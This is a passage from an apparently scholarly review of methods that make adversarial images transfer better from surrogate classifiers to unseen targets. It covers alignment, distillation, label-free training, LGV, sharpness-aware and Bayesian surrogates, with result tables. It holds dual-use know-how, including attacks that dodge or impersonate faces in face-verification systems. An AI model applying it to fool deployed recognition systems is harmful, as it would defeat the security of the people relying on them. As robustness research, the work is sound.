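Suppose the surrogate classifies an altered image of a school bus as a lorry. If the reference model still labels it a bus, the adversarial loss pushes the surrogate back towards "bus", much as adversarial training would. If the reference model also labels it a lorry, the two already agree and the loss leaves that weakness in place. Over many images, this should remove the weaknesses that only the surrogate has and keep those both networks share, which an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues describe the aim more loosely, as capturing common adversarial features.

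### Does it repair transfer to transformers?

Chen and colleagues report that SAA improves transfer from a ResNet-50 to transformers by 25.5% to 39.1% over Model Alignment. These are relative increases. They fine-tuned public pretrained weights for one epoch and attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with MI-FGSM at 16/255. Averaged over the four transformer targets (ViT-B, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MobileViT), the success rates are:

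| Reference model | Model Alignment (%) | SAA (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.0 | 43.1 | 12.1 | 39.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 14.3 | 31.3% |
| ViT-B | 37.5 | 47.1 | 9.6 | 25.5% |
| Swin-B | 29.9 | 41.2 | 11.3 | 37.7% |

The unaligned ResNet-50 scores 29.0%, so SAA improves on it substantially with every reference model. But the 39.1% comes from an unfair comparison. The reference in that row seems to be the same network that the surrogate started from, because Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of the two networks' outputs before alignment as exactly 1.0000. Under Model Alignment, a surrogate learns essentially nothing from a copy of itself. Ma and colleagues always used an independently trained network as the reference, even when its architecture was the same as the surrogate's.

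In the last two rows, one of the four targets has the same architecture as the reference model. It is probably the same network, since the weights all come from one public library. Without ViT-B as a target, the averages in the ViT-B row are 43.9% for Model Alignment and 54.7% for SAA, so the gain doesn't depend on that target.

The DenseNet-121 row is the cleanest test because the surrogate and the reference are both CNNs and all the targets are transformers. It also has the highest success rates and the largest gain in points. These results support the method but weaken the reasoning behind it. Chen and colleagues designed the local loss to bridge the different spatial features of CNNs and transformers, yet aligning one CNN with another worked best for attacking transformers. The choice of reference also matters as much as the new losses. Over the nine targets other than ResNet-50, plain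 Model Alignment with DenseNet-121 averages 63.9%, the same as SAA with ViT-B.

Alignment only partly fixes transfer to ViT-B, the target least like a CNN. The highest success rate on it is 30.5%, up from 9.4% without alignment. A fine-tuned DRA surrogate of the same architecture reached 58.5% on a ViT-B/16 at the same budget, using plain PGD.

Transfer in the other direction, from a ViT to CNNs, improves more. With ResNet-50 as the reference, adversarial examples from a ViT-B surrogate fool VGG19 58.1% of the time before alignment, 66.9% after Model Alignment and 86.1% after SAA. For Inception-v3 the figures are 44.4%, 51.5% and 78.0%.

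As with DRA, fine-tuning the surrogate helps less when the attack is stronger. Chen and colleagues combined momentum with three kinds of image transformation, including one in the frequency domain, and ran this attack on the ResNet-50 before and after SAA with a ViT-B reference. SAA raised the success rate on MobileViT from 89.8% to 94.7% but lowered it on PVT-v2 from 87.1% to 84.4%.

### The asymmetry does not always hold

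The same experiments contradict one of Ma and colleagues' clearest findings. In their tests, a ViT-B/16 reference damaged the ResNet-50 surrogate. When Chen and colleagues applied Model Alignment to the same pair of architectures, it helped against every target other than ResNet-50 itself:

| Change in success (points), ResNet-50 aligned with ViT-B | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Swin |
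|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (PGD, 4/255) | −10.0 | −12.8 | −8.5 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
| Chen and colleagues (MI-FGSM, 16/255) | +15.1 | +17.7 | +12.5 | +9.1 | +8.5 |

With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, the original pattern nearly reverses. Chen and colleagues found that a ViT-B reference raised the surrogate's success on Swin-B from 42.1% to 53.9%, while a ResNet-50 reference lowered it to 40.0%. With a Swin-B reference, the DenseNet became less successful on transformers, which they cite as evidence that matching predictions fails when the architectures are too different. But a ResNet-50 reference causes losses of about the same size, even though ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are both CNNs.

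The two groups used different attacks, budgets and weights, and any of these could explain the difference. The weights are the most likely cause. Ma and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 fooled VGG19 71.5% of the time with MI-FGSM at 8/255, while Chen and colleagues' succeeded only 54.2% of the time at twice the budget, though on different targets and test images. Chen and colleagues may have started with a worse surrogate, which almost any reference model could improve. The effect of a reference model depends on the particular pair of networks, so a general rule against aligning a CNN with a transformer would not be safe.

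### Which loss does the work?

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of SAA separately on a ResNet-50 surrogate with a ViT-B reference. Their ablation gives 45.8% for the global loss alone, but every figure in that row is identical to the main result for the *ResNet-50* reference. The main result for the ViT-B reference is 53.5%. With that correction, and assuming that the other rows used ViT-B as stated, the averages are:

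| Losses | Nine targets (%) | Four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 29.0 |
| Global (Model Alignment) | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Global and local | 50.1 | 34.1 |
| Global and adversarial | 58.4 | 44.9 |
| All three | 63.9 | 47.1 |

In the published ablation, the global loss adds 3.6 points and the local loss a further 4.3. After the correction, the global loss adds 11.3 points, more than any other part, and adding only the local loss to it makes the surrogate worse. Most of SAA's improvement over Model Alignment on transformers comes from the adversarial loss, although its weight is only 0.02.

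The local loss seems to help when combined with the adversarial loss, though probably by less than the table suggests. Without the local loss, success on VGG19 is 53.0%, slightly below the unaligned surrogate's 54.2%, while every other target except ResNet-50 improves on the unaligned surrogate by at least ten points. The 53.0% looks like an outlier or a misprint. Excluding VGG19 reduces the local loss's contribution from 5.5 points to 2.8.

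The average also depends on how the two added losses are defined. It falls from 63.9% to 59.6% when the attack inside the adversarial loss pushes away from the surrogate's own clean prediction instead of the reference model's. It falls to 57.8% when the local loss uses the reference model's full probabilities instead of a single top label, which is no better than omitting the local loss.

### How long to align

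Ma and colleagues warn that a surrogate aligned for too long may overfit to its reference model and lose some of the gain in transfer. They therefore stop after one epoch, and also suggest softening the probabilities or using several reference models. The concern is sensible given MTA's failure with Inception-ResNet-V2, but they publish no measurements of transfer at different lengths of training.

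Chen and colleagues trained for longer, and average transfer with SAA kept improving until about the ninth epoch. This doesn't rule out overfitting for plain Model Alignment, because SAA's attack produces new training images as the surrogate changes. Their average also includes the ViT-B target, where success could keep rising because the surrogate is learning to imitate that network.

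## Can a better surrogate be trained from scratch?

Model Alignment adjusts a trained classifier for one epoch. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, instead trained a new network from random weights on the outputs of an existing classifier. They called the new network a Dark Surrogate Model (DSM). The procedure is knowledge distillation, which engineers normally use to compress a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student". Here the teacher is the attacker's reference model and the student is the surrogate. "Dark knowledge" is an established name for the information in the probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong labels.

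### What a soft label adds

This example uses a photograph of a papillon, a small dog with large ears, and only three labels. The last two rows show how one gradient step of size 1 would change the surrogate's logits.

| | Papillon | Chihuahua | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's current output | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label from the reference model | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
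| Change from the hard label | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Change from the soft label | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The hard label pushes "chihuahua" and "goldfish" down equally, although the photograph looks much more like a chihuahua than a goldfish. The soft label leaves "papillon" unchanged and corrects the ranking of the other two. To match it, the surrogate has to detect features that papillons share with chihuahuas. Yang, Xiao and Yu argue that an attack depends on the surrogate detecting such features, because the attack works by changing how much an image resembles each class.

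The reference model learned from hard labels, so its outputs on its own training images are nearly hard labels too. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 gives almost every training image a top probability close to 1. DSM therefore trains on blended images. Its default method, CutMix, cuts a random rectangle out of one picture and pastes it into another, which noticeably lowers the reference model's confidence on about 40% of the images.

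CutMix comes with its own labelling rule. If a third of the papillon photograph now comes from a picture of a Persian cat, the label becomes two thirds papillon and one third Persian cat, even if the pasted rectangle shows only the sofa. DSM drops this rule and asks the reference model what it sees. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the blended image, and $p_w$ and $p_s$ for the two models' probabilities as before, the surrogate minimises

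$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\sum_i p_{w,i}(\tilde{x})\,\log p_{s,i}(\tilde{x}).$$

This is the part of Model Alignment's KL loss that depends on the surrogate, so both losses have the same gradient. The two methods differ in their starting point, length of training and use of blended images.

Because DSM trains the surrogate from random weights, it needs only one existing classifier, whereas Model Alignment needs two. In most of their experiments, Yang, Xiao and Yu gave the surrogate and the reference model the same architecture.

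### Gains for three surrogate architectures

On ImageNet they trained ResNet18, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 surrogates and attacked 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The nine targets were three ordinary Inception-type networks and six defended models. The attack, TI-DI-MI-TG, combines momentum with several image and gradient transformations. These are the average success rates over the nine targets:

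| Surrogate | Ordinary training (%) | ResNet18 as reference (%) | DenseNet121 as reference (%) | MobileNetV2 as reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 60.4 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |

Distillation helps in all nine combinations. A ResNet18 that learns from another ResNet18 gains 18 points over its reference model, without any information about a third network. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea behind earlier work on distillation for transfer, which is that a distilled surrogate succeeds because it imitates an ensemble of other models.

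A reference model with the same architecture as the surrogate is a safe choice but never the best one. DenseNet121, the deepest of the three, is the worst reference for every surrogate. Ma and colleagues also found that smaller networks made better reference models. But DenseNet121 has fewer parameters than ResNet18, so depth or accuracy may matter more here than size. Yang, Xiao and Yu leave the choice of reference model as an open problem.

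Unlike DRA's gain, this one also holds under a stronger attack, TI-DI-MI-TG. With plain MI-FGSM, the ResNet18 surrogate improves from 40.0% to 57.7%, almost the same gain as with TI-DI-MI-TG. The other two architectures gain slightly more under the stronger attack. Distillation therefore seems to improve transfer in a way that averaging gradients over altered images does not.

For targeted attacks, they distilled from a ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained with very small perturbations. Such models were already the best available surrogates for targeted transfer. Attacks on the distilled network made Inception-V4 return the chosen label 59.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for attacks on the reference model itself. The smallest gain on any target model was 6.9 percentage points.

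### Is it the soft labels or the blended images?

Blending alone makes the surrogate worse. Yang, Xiao and Yu trained ResNet18s with the standard labels on ImageNet images altered with CutMix, Mixup (which averages two whole images) and Cutout (which blanks out a square).

| ResNet18 surrogate | Average success over nine targets (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.4 |
| Cutout, standard labels | 58.4 |
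| Mixup, standard labels | 53.5 |
| CutMix, standard labels | 52.0 |
| CutMix, labels from the reference model (DSM) | 78.3 |

The last two rows differ only in the labels, and 26 points separate them.

Soft labels without blending barely help on CIFAR-10. One-step FGSM examples from an ordinarily trained DenseNet121 fooled a ResNet18 45.2% of the time. Training the DenseNet121 with soft labels raised this to 46.2%, and using both soft labels and CutMix raised it to 72.2%. On ImageNet, where the reference model's predictions on its training images are less confident, soft labels help by themselves and blending adds a smaller amount. Yang, Xiao and Yu also tried mixing the soft and hard labels in varying proportions, as an earlier distillation method had done. The success rate rose steadily with the soft label's share and was highest with the soft label alone.

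Their test on face verification most clearly separates the effects of the two ingredients. A face verification system converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings point in similar directions. Engineers build one by training a classifier with one label per person and using the output of its second-to-last layer as the embedding. Here, a soft label records which other people a face resembles. The surrogate was a 50-layer network, the targets were four public systems (FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace), and the perturbation budget was 8/255. A dodging attack alters a photograph so that it no longer matches the same person, and an impersonation attack alters it so that it matches somebody else.

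| Average success over four systems (%) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.4 | 66.7 |
| Soft labels | 91.1 | 73.5 |
| Soft labels and CutMix | 95.3 | 80.2 |

Each ingredient contributes about half of the gain. Impersonation is the more informative test because the attacker must match one particular person. The impersonation success rate on ArcFace rose from 60.6% to 76.8%.

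### Learning from several reference models

If one reference model helps, several different ones might help more. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 as reference models. In the curriculum scheme, the surrogate alternates between learning from one reference model and the other every four epochs. In the joint scheme, it learns from both at every step, and the loss is the average of the two KL divergences. As with Model Alignment, this is equivalent to learning from the reference models' average output.

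The only target was a GoogLeNet:

| Success rate (%) on GoogLeNet | One step (FGSM) | Ten steps (PGD) | Seconds for 10,000 PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78 | 93 | 70 |
| DenseNet-161 | 76 | 91 | 140 |
| Both together, outputs averaged | 77 | 96 | 201 |
| Curriculum surrogate | 86 | 95 | 33 |
| Joint surrogate | 83 | 93 | 32 |

The one-step result is striking because FGSM on GoogLeNet's own gradient succeeds only 88% of the time. The advantage disappears under PGD. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the surrogate matches the target's decision boundary close to the image but not further out, and support this with a plot of the boundaries around one photograph of a cat.

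The experiment has a serious gap because it doesn't include an ordinary ResNet-18, which would have been just as fast. Without that comparison, the effect of distillation can't be separated from the effect of the architecture. The perturbations are also very large, with a root-mean-square change of about 25 out of 255, when the usual limit on any single pixel is 16. At that size, even an undistilled ResNet-50 succeeds 93% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Pradhan and colleagues also chose which settings to report based on attack success against GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet was not a held-out target.

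Their ablations are more useful. The reference model divides its logits by the temperature $\tau$ before computing probabilities, so a higher $\tau$ gives softer labels. At $\tau = 5$, the papillon's soft label of (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) becomes (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 5 lowered PGD success in all eight comparisons, by one to ten points. So softer labels alone don't help. With a high temperature, the surrogate learns that the dog looks quite like a goldfish, whereas CutMix softens the label by changing what is in the picture.

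They also varied $\alpha$, the weight on the hard label, and concluded that setting it to 0.3 instead of 0 improves transfer. This conclusion would contradict Yang, Xiao and Yu, but the results hardly support it. Across the eight combinations of two schemes, two temperatures and two learning rates, PGD success rose in two, stayed the same in two and fell in four.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had already gone further by distilling the input gradient as well as the outputs. Their surrogate learns from reference models of different architecture types, and a second loss penalises the squared distance between its input gradient and a combination of theirs. Adding the reference models' gradients can fail when they conflict. If one gradient is (3, 0) and the other is (−1, 1), the sum is (2, 1), which points away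 from the second. The method first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which leaves (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (1.5, 2.5), would raise both models' losses. This targets gradient similarity more directly than matching outputs does, and Yang, Guo and colleagues report that it significantly improves transfer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Training without labels or a reference model

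Distillation still needs a good classifier to learn from, and training that classifier takes a large labelled dataset. Wang, Guo and Wang (2024) avoid both requirements in *AGS* (Affordable and Generalizable Substitute training) by training the surrogate from scratch on unlabelled images, which can come from a different domain than the target's.

AGS builds on contrastive learning, a way to train a network without labels. The ordinary version makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring. The network turns each view into a feature vector, and training pulls the two vectors together while pushing them away from those of other images. In this way the network learns what stays the same about a picture when its details change. AGS adds two things:

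1. Adversary-centric contrastive learning makes a third view by adding a slight adversarial perturbation. The objective treats this view as another copy of the same image and brings all three together.
2. Adversarial invariant learning alters the adversarial view further, with augmentations of various strengths, and trains the network to keep its representation of that view unchanged.

The first addition amounts to a mild form of adversarial training without labels. A faint pattern that a tiny perturbation can erase does not help match the third view to the other two, so training encourages the network to rely on sturdier features. The second addition probably helps an attacker more directly, because an adversarial example whose features survive cropping and recolouring may also work on a different network.

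Wang, Guo and Wang report that AGS matches or outperforms surrogates pretrained on the full ImageNet training set. Their targets included vision transformers, robustly trained classifiers, and models for object detection and segmentation. However, they compare AGS with ordinary pretrained surrogates, which are now a weak baseline.

*PGA* (2026) cuts the data requirement much further. It trains a ResNet-18 surrogate on only 4,000 unlabelled images, using a curriculum of increasingly hard discrimination tasks, and then trains a perturbation generator against that surrogate. One experiment varied the surrogate's training method and kept the generator's fixed. At a budget of 16/255, the average success rate on CNNs was 65.4% with the new method and 54.2% with SimSiam, a standard label-free method. On transformers and similar networks, the rates were 43.3% and 33.0%, respectively. With the full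 method, halving the number of images to 2,000 lowered the success rate by only four to five points. Training on 4,000 pictures of flowers still gave 64.4% on the CNNs, which were all ImageNet classifiers.

### What the attacker needs, and the comparison with fine-tuning

| Method | Other models | Labels | Images in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM | One trained classifier | None beyond the classifier's outputs | ImageNet or CIFAR-10 training set |
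| Curriculum or joint distillation | Two trained classifiers | Optional | CIFAR-10 training set |
| AGS | None | None | Unlabelled, possibly from another domain |
| PGA | None | None | 4,000, unlabelled |

Model Alignment requires about as much as DSM, plus a second classifier. DRA needs labelled images and a pretrained surrogate. Of the methods covered here, an attacker who has none of these can use only AGS or PGA, even if fine-tuning works better.

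No experiment has shown a surrogate trained from scratch beating a fine-tuned one under equal conditions. Yang, Xiao and Yu compared DSM with ordinary, mildly robust and differently distilled surrogates. Pradhan and colleagues compared their surrogate with its reference models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DSM and AGS both score below Model Alignment and far below DRA, but they used their own trained networks instead of the common ResNet-50, so the scores reflect both the training method and the architecture.

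DSM and Model Alignment would be easy to compare fairly, because their losses have the same gradient. A researcher could train one surrogate from random weights and fine-tune another from pretrained weights, using the same reference model, architecture and blended images for both. If the fine-tuned surrogate did as well, an attacker with a pretrained network would have little reason to train another from scratch.

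## Does tuning a surrogate's weights towards flat regions of the loss help?

Distillation and alignment train a surrogate to agree with another model. The methods in this section instead use the shape of the surrogate's own loss. Most search for weights in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, in the hope that attacks on the surrogate will transfer better. Unlike MTA, all of these methods adjust the weights only to lower the surrogate's own loss, not to make the resulting attacks better at fooling another model.

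### Two kinds of flatness

A network's loss depends on both its weights and the image, so it can be flat in either. The connection to transfer is simpler for flatness around the adversarial image. Suppose the target's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. An image at a wide peak of the surrogate's loss can then be a stronger attack on the target than an image at a higher but sharper peak. Near a peak of height $h$ and curvature $c$, the loss at a distance $s$ from the peak is about $h - cs^2/2$. If the shift is 1, an image at a sharp peak with $h = 10$ and $c = 16$ has a loss of 10 on the surrogate but only 2 on the target. An image at a wider peak with $h = 8$ and $c = 4$ has a loss of 8 on the surrogate and 6 on the target.

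Flatness in weight space is less directly connected to transfer. One possibility is that it brings flatness around the image with it. If the first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$W(x + \delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\Big)x,$$

so changing the pixels by $\delta$ has the same effect as a particular change to the first-layer weights. A network whose loss on $x$ hardly responds to small weight changes should therefore hardly respond to small pixel changes either. But training usually measures flatness as an average over clean images, while the attacker needs it at adversarial ones.

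Another possibility is that slightly different versions of the surrogate can substitute for the unknown target, so an adversarial example that fools many of them may be more likely to fool the target too. A flat region would help because the attacker can change the weights further before the network stops working as a classifier.

### LGV: collecting weights at a high learning rate

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) first added fresh Gaussian noise to a ResNet-50's weights at every attack step, which raised success on all eight targets by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points. Adding noise directly to the input gradient did not help. Noise in the weights changes the gradient only in ways that a slightly different network would, so it gives the attack more useful variation.

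LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity", gets this variety from training:

1. Start with a pretrained classifier and train it for ten more epochs at a constant, high learning rate. For the ResNet-50 this was 0.05, half the rate at the start of ordinary training.
2. Save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 sets.
3. Shuffle the sets and run I-FGSM, taking the gradient for each step from the next set.

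The extra training uses the ordinary classification loss, with no term for flatness or transfer. The high learning rate pushes the weights out of the minimum they had reached and keeps them moving. Since each attack step uses only one set of weights, the attack needs no more gradient computations than before.

Gubri and colleagues tested LGV with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly. The ResNet-50 target has the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights.

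| Success rate (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 45.3 | 29.6 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary surrogate with weight noise | 60.6 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary surrogate, resizing and momentum | 81.2 | 63.8 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |
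| LGV, resizing and momentum | 96.9 | 89.6 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 45.4 |

LGV with the basic attack succeeds more often on every target than the ordinary surrogate with random resizing and momentum. Adding those two refinements to LGV raises its success further, with the largest gain on Inception-v3. But adding the skip-connection attack SGM lowers LGV's success on the ResNet-50 target from 95.4% to 86.9%.

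Gubri and colleagues used the eight targets, with separate images, to choose the learning rate, so the targets were not completely held out. This probably made little difference, since any rate between 0.01 and 0.1 worked reliably. At a rate of 1, training became chaotic and success on the ResNet-50 target fell to 9%.

### Flatness is not enough

To find out whether LGV works because its weights lie in a flatter region, Gubri and colleagues measured the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions.

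| ResNet-50 weights | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 558 | 16,258 |
| A single LGV set | 168 | 4,295 |
| Average of the LGV sets | 30 | 1,837 |

A single set of LGV weights is more than three times flatter than the ordinary weights by either measure, but it is generally a worse surrogate. The average of the sets is even flatter and is a much better surrogate. Flatness alone therefore can't explain the gain, and something about combining the weights must also matter.

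Gubri and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the LGV sets mattered. They kept the average of the sets but replaced each set's deviation from it. Success on DenseNet-201 was 50.0% with random deviations and 62.2% with deviations borrowed from a second LGV run that started from an independently trained network. Across all targets and two kinds of perturbation budget, the borrowed deviations did 8.6 points better than random ones and 7.5 points worse than the original ones. The extra training evidently finds directions of variation that are useful even around a different network.

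### What early stopping adds

Gubri and colleagues tested the flatness explanation further in their later study of early stopping. They began with a rival explanation, that networks learn robust features (ones that survive small perturbations) before brittle ones. Stopping early would then leave the surrogate with mostly robust features, which other networks are more likely to share.

To test this, they trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly brittle ones. Transfer from both surrogates peaked partway through training and then declined. Under the rival explanation, attacks from the second surrogate should have kept improving as it learned more of the brittle features. They also used an ordinary surrogate to attack targets trained on the altered datasets, and the best point to stop training the surrogate was the same whether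 the target relied on robust or brittle features.

Flatness matched the results better. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the learning rate was cut tenfold at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100. The largest eigenvalue and the trace both dropped immediately after each cut, just as transfer jumped. Transfer to each of the ten targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55, then fell as sharpness slowly rose. With a constant learning rate, transfer had no peak. This evidence is only a correlation, because cutting the learning rate also changes other things, such as how well the network fits its training data.

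Training for flatness directly is a stronger test. SAM, the sharpness-aware method mentioned earlier, first moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the training loss fastest. It then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights:

$$e = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\lVert\nabla_w L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w L(w + e).$$

For small $\rho$, SAM approximately minimises $L(w) + \rho\lVert\nabla_w L(w)\rVert$, so it favours weights where the loss is low and flat. Gubri and colleagues tried seven training methods that reduce sharpness, and all improved transfer. SAM beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points and worked best with an unusually large $\rho$. At that $\rho$, the surrogate was about as accurate on clean images as an ordinarily trained one, so the gain doesn't come from SAM producing a better classifier.

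Gubri and colleagues compare the loss to a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between its sides. Lowering the rate lets them descend to the floor, but further training takes them into a deep, narrow hole where the network's features are too specific to transfer. The comparison also fits LGV. Raising the learning rate would put each set of weights back on the valley's sides, where it makes a poor surrogate, but the average of the sets would lie near the floor.

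LGV worked best when it started from a SAM-trained network, which suggests that finding a flat region and varying the weights within it have separate benefits. The harm from sharp regions of the loss may depend on the target model. On ImageNet, transfer to the CNN targets declined late in training, but transfer to the two vision transformers held steady.

### The "more Bayesian" surrogate

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, combine the two benefits in one method. An ordinary network has a single set of weights. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data well. The attack looks for a perturbation $\Delta x$ within the budget that maximises the average loss over $M$ networks drawn from the posterior:

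$$\max_{\Delta x}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L(x + \Delta x, y; w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid \text{data}).$$

It can draw new networks at every step, so there is no fixed set of models for the perturbation to overfit.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network. Li and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the surrogate's weights, so drawing a network means adding noise to those weights. They then fine-tune the surrogate so that the noisy networks are good classifiers too. Computing the loss on many noisy networks at every training step would be expensive, so they use only the worst one:

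$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\Delta w}\; L(w + \Delta w), \qquad \Delta w^* \approx \lambda\, \frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\lVert \nabla_w L(w)\rVert}.$$

The worst change to the weights, $\Delta w^*$, is SAM's first step with $\lambda$ in place of $\rho$, so Li and colleagues arrive at nearly the same training objective as SAM from a different starting point. Their update differs slightly because they linearise the loss, which produces a Hessian term, and estimate that term from the gradients at two nearby points.

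An improved version learns the spread of the Gaussian using SWAG, which saves the weights throughout fine-tuning, centres the Gaussian on their average, and adds more noise to weights that varied more. This resembles LGV, except that the attacker draws new weights from the Gaussian instead of reusing the saved ones.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs and attacked ImageNet images with I-FGSM and a budget of 8/255:

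| Success rate (%) | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 39.2 | 29.2 | 35.6 | 15.6 |
| Weight noise, no fine-tuning | 66.7 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 31.0 |
| Weight noise after fine-tuning | 93.5 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning with SWAG | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 73.2 |

Weight noise alone nearly doubles the success rate on most of these targets, and fine-tuning adds another 20 to 35 points. Learning the spread of the noise matters most on Inception-v3, where there was the most room for improvement. Every fine-tuned surrogate in the table also uses noise, so these results don't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. Transfer improves as the flattening strength $\lambda$ increases, but drops sharply once $\lambda$ is too large.

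Over ten CNN targets, the full method averages a 91.3% success rate, compared with 72.3% for LGV. The two methods also differ in how they choose weights during the attack, so the SAM-like objective may not be responsible for the gap. On a ViT-B, the full method succeeds 21.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for LGV and 4.7% for an ordinary surrogate. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it reaches 11.0%, barely above the ordinary surrogate's 9.3%.

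DRA makes the surrogate a worse classifier, but this kind of fine-tuning can improve transfer without doing so. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.7% to 92.7%, and the lowest accuracy among 100 noisy networks rose from 90.6% to 91.9%. LGV, however, reduced its surrogate's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%.

A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), also randomly changes the input, so the attack averages over varied images as well as varied networks.

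### Flatness for targeted attacks

SASD-WS (CVPR 2024) combines flatness with self-distillation to improve targeted attacks. Self-distillation is distillation between networks of the same architecture. The "SASD" part, sharpness-aware self-distillation, trains the surrogate with a fine-tuned copy of itself as the teacher and uses a sharpness-aware objective to steer the surrogate towards a flat region.

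"WS" stands for weight scaling, which rescales the surrogate's weights to approximate an ensemble of many pruned copies, each with some connections removed. This gives the attacker some of the benefit of varied surrogates without running each one. The method optimises flatness and agreement with the teacher, and has no term for success on another target. Measuring how much of its gain comes from flatness would require a comparison with ordinary self-distillation using the same weight scaling.

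### Adversarial Weight Tuning

All the methods so far finish training the surrogate before the attack begins. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces AWT, which instead adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack, using only the image under attack. AWT needs no training set, so an attacker who has only a pretrained classifier can use it.

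Let $x'_t$ be the adversarial image after $t$ steps. At each step, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\eta\rVert \leq \rho}\; \Big[L(x'_t, y; \theta + \eta) + L(x, y; \theta + \eta)\Big].$$

The first term trains the surrogate to classify the current adversarial image correctly, and the second keeps it correct on the clean image. The inner maximum is SAM's change to the weights. AWT therefore alternates between sharpness-aware adversarial training on one image and an attack on that image, then restores the original weights.

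Training the surrogate to resist the attack may seem self-defeating, but it also flattens the loss around the adversarial image. To a first approximation,

$$L(x'_t, y; \theta) \approx L(x'_{t-1}, y; \theta) + (x'_t - x'_{t-1}) \cdot \nabla_x L(x'_{t-1}, y; \theta).$$

If the last attack step followed the signs of the gradient, the dot product equals the step size times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Lowering the loss at the new image therefore tends to shrink the input gradient at the previous image. It also removes the weaknesses that are easiest to fix, as in AEG.

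#### The two propositions

Chen and colleagues support the method with two propositions. The first concerns a small change $\eta$ to the weights. It states that some change $\delta$ to the image makes the original network's output nearly match that of the altered network:

$$\lVert f_{\theta+\eta}(x) - f_\theta(x+\delta) \rVert \leq \gamma.$$

They take this to mean that changes to the image can stand in for the difference between the surrogate and the target. But the proof works equally well with no change to the image ($\delta = 0$), because it relies on the fact that a tiny change to the weights barely changes the output. A separately trained target is not a tiny change away from the surrogate, even when the two have the same architecture.

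The second proposition is that the length of the input gradient is positively correlated with the length of the weight gradient. If so, flattening the loss in weight space should also flatten it around the image. The proof replaces dot products with products of lengths, which ignores the angles between the vectors, so it doesn't establish the correlation.

Measurements on six networks do show that the lengths of the two gradients correlate strongly across images (0.82 to 0.98). But a simpler explanation is that both gradients contain the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is small when the network is confidently right and large when it is wrong. Both will therefore be short on easy images and long on hard ones. The correlation doesn't show that changing the weights to shorten one gradient would shorten the other.

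#### Results

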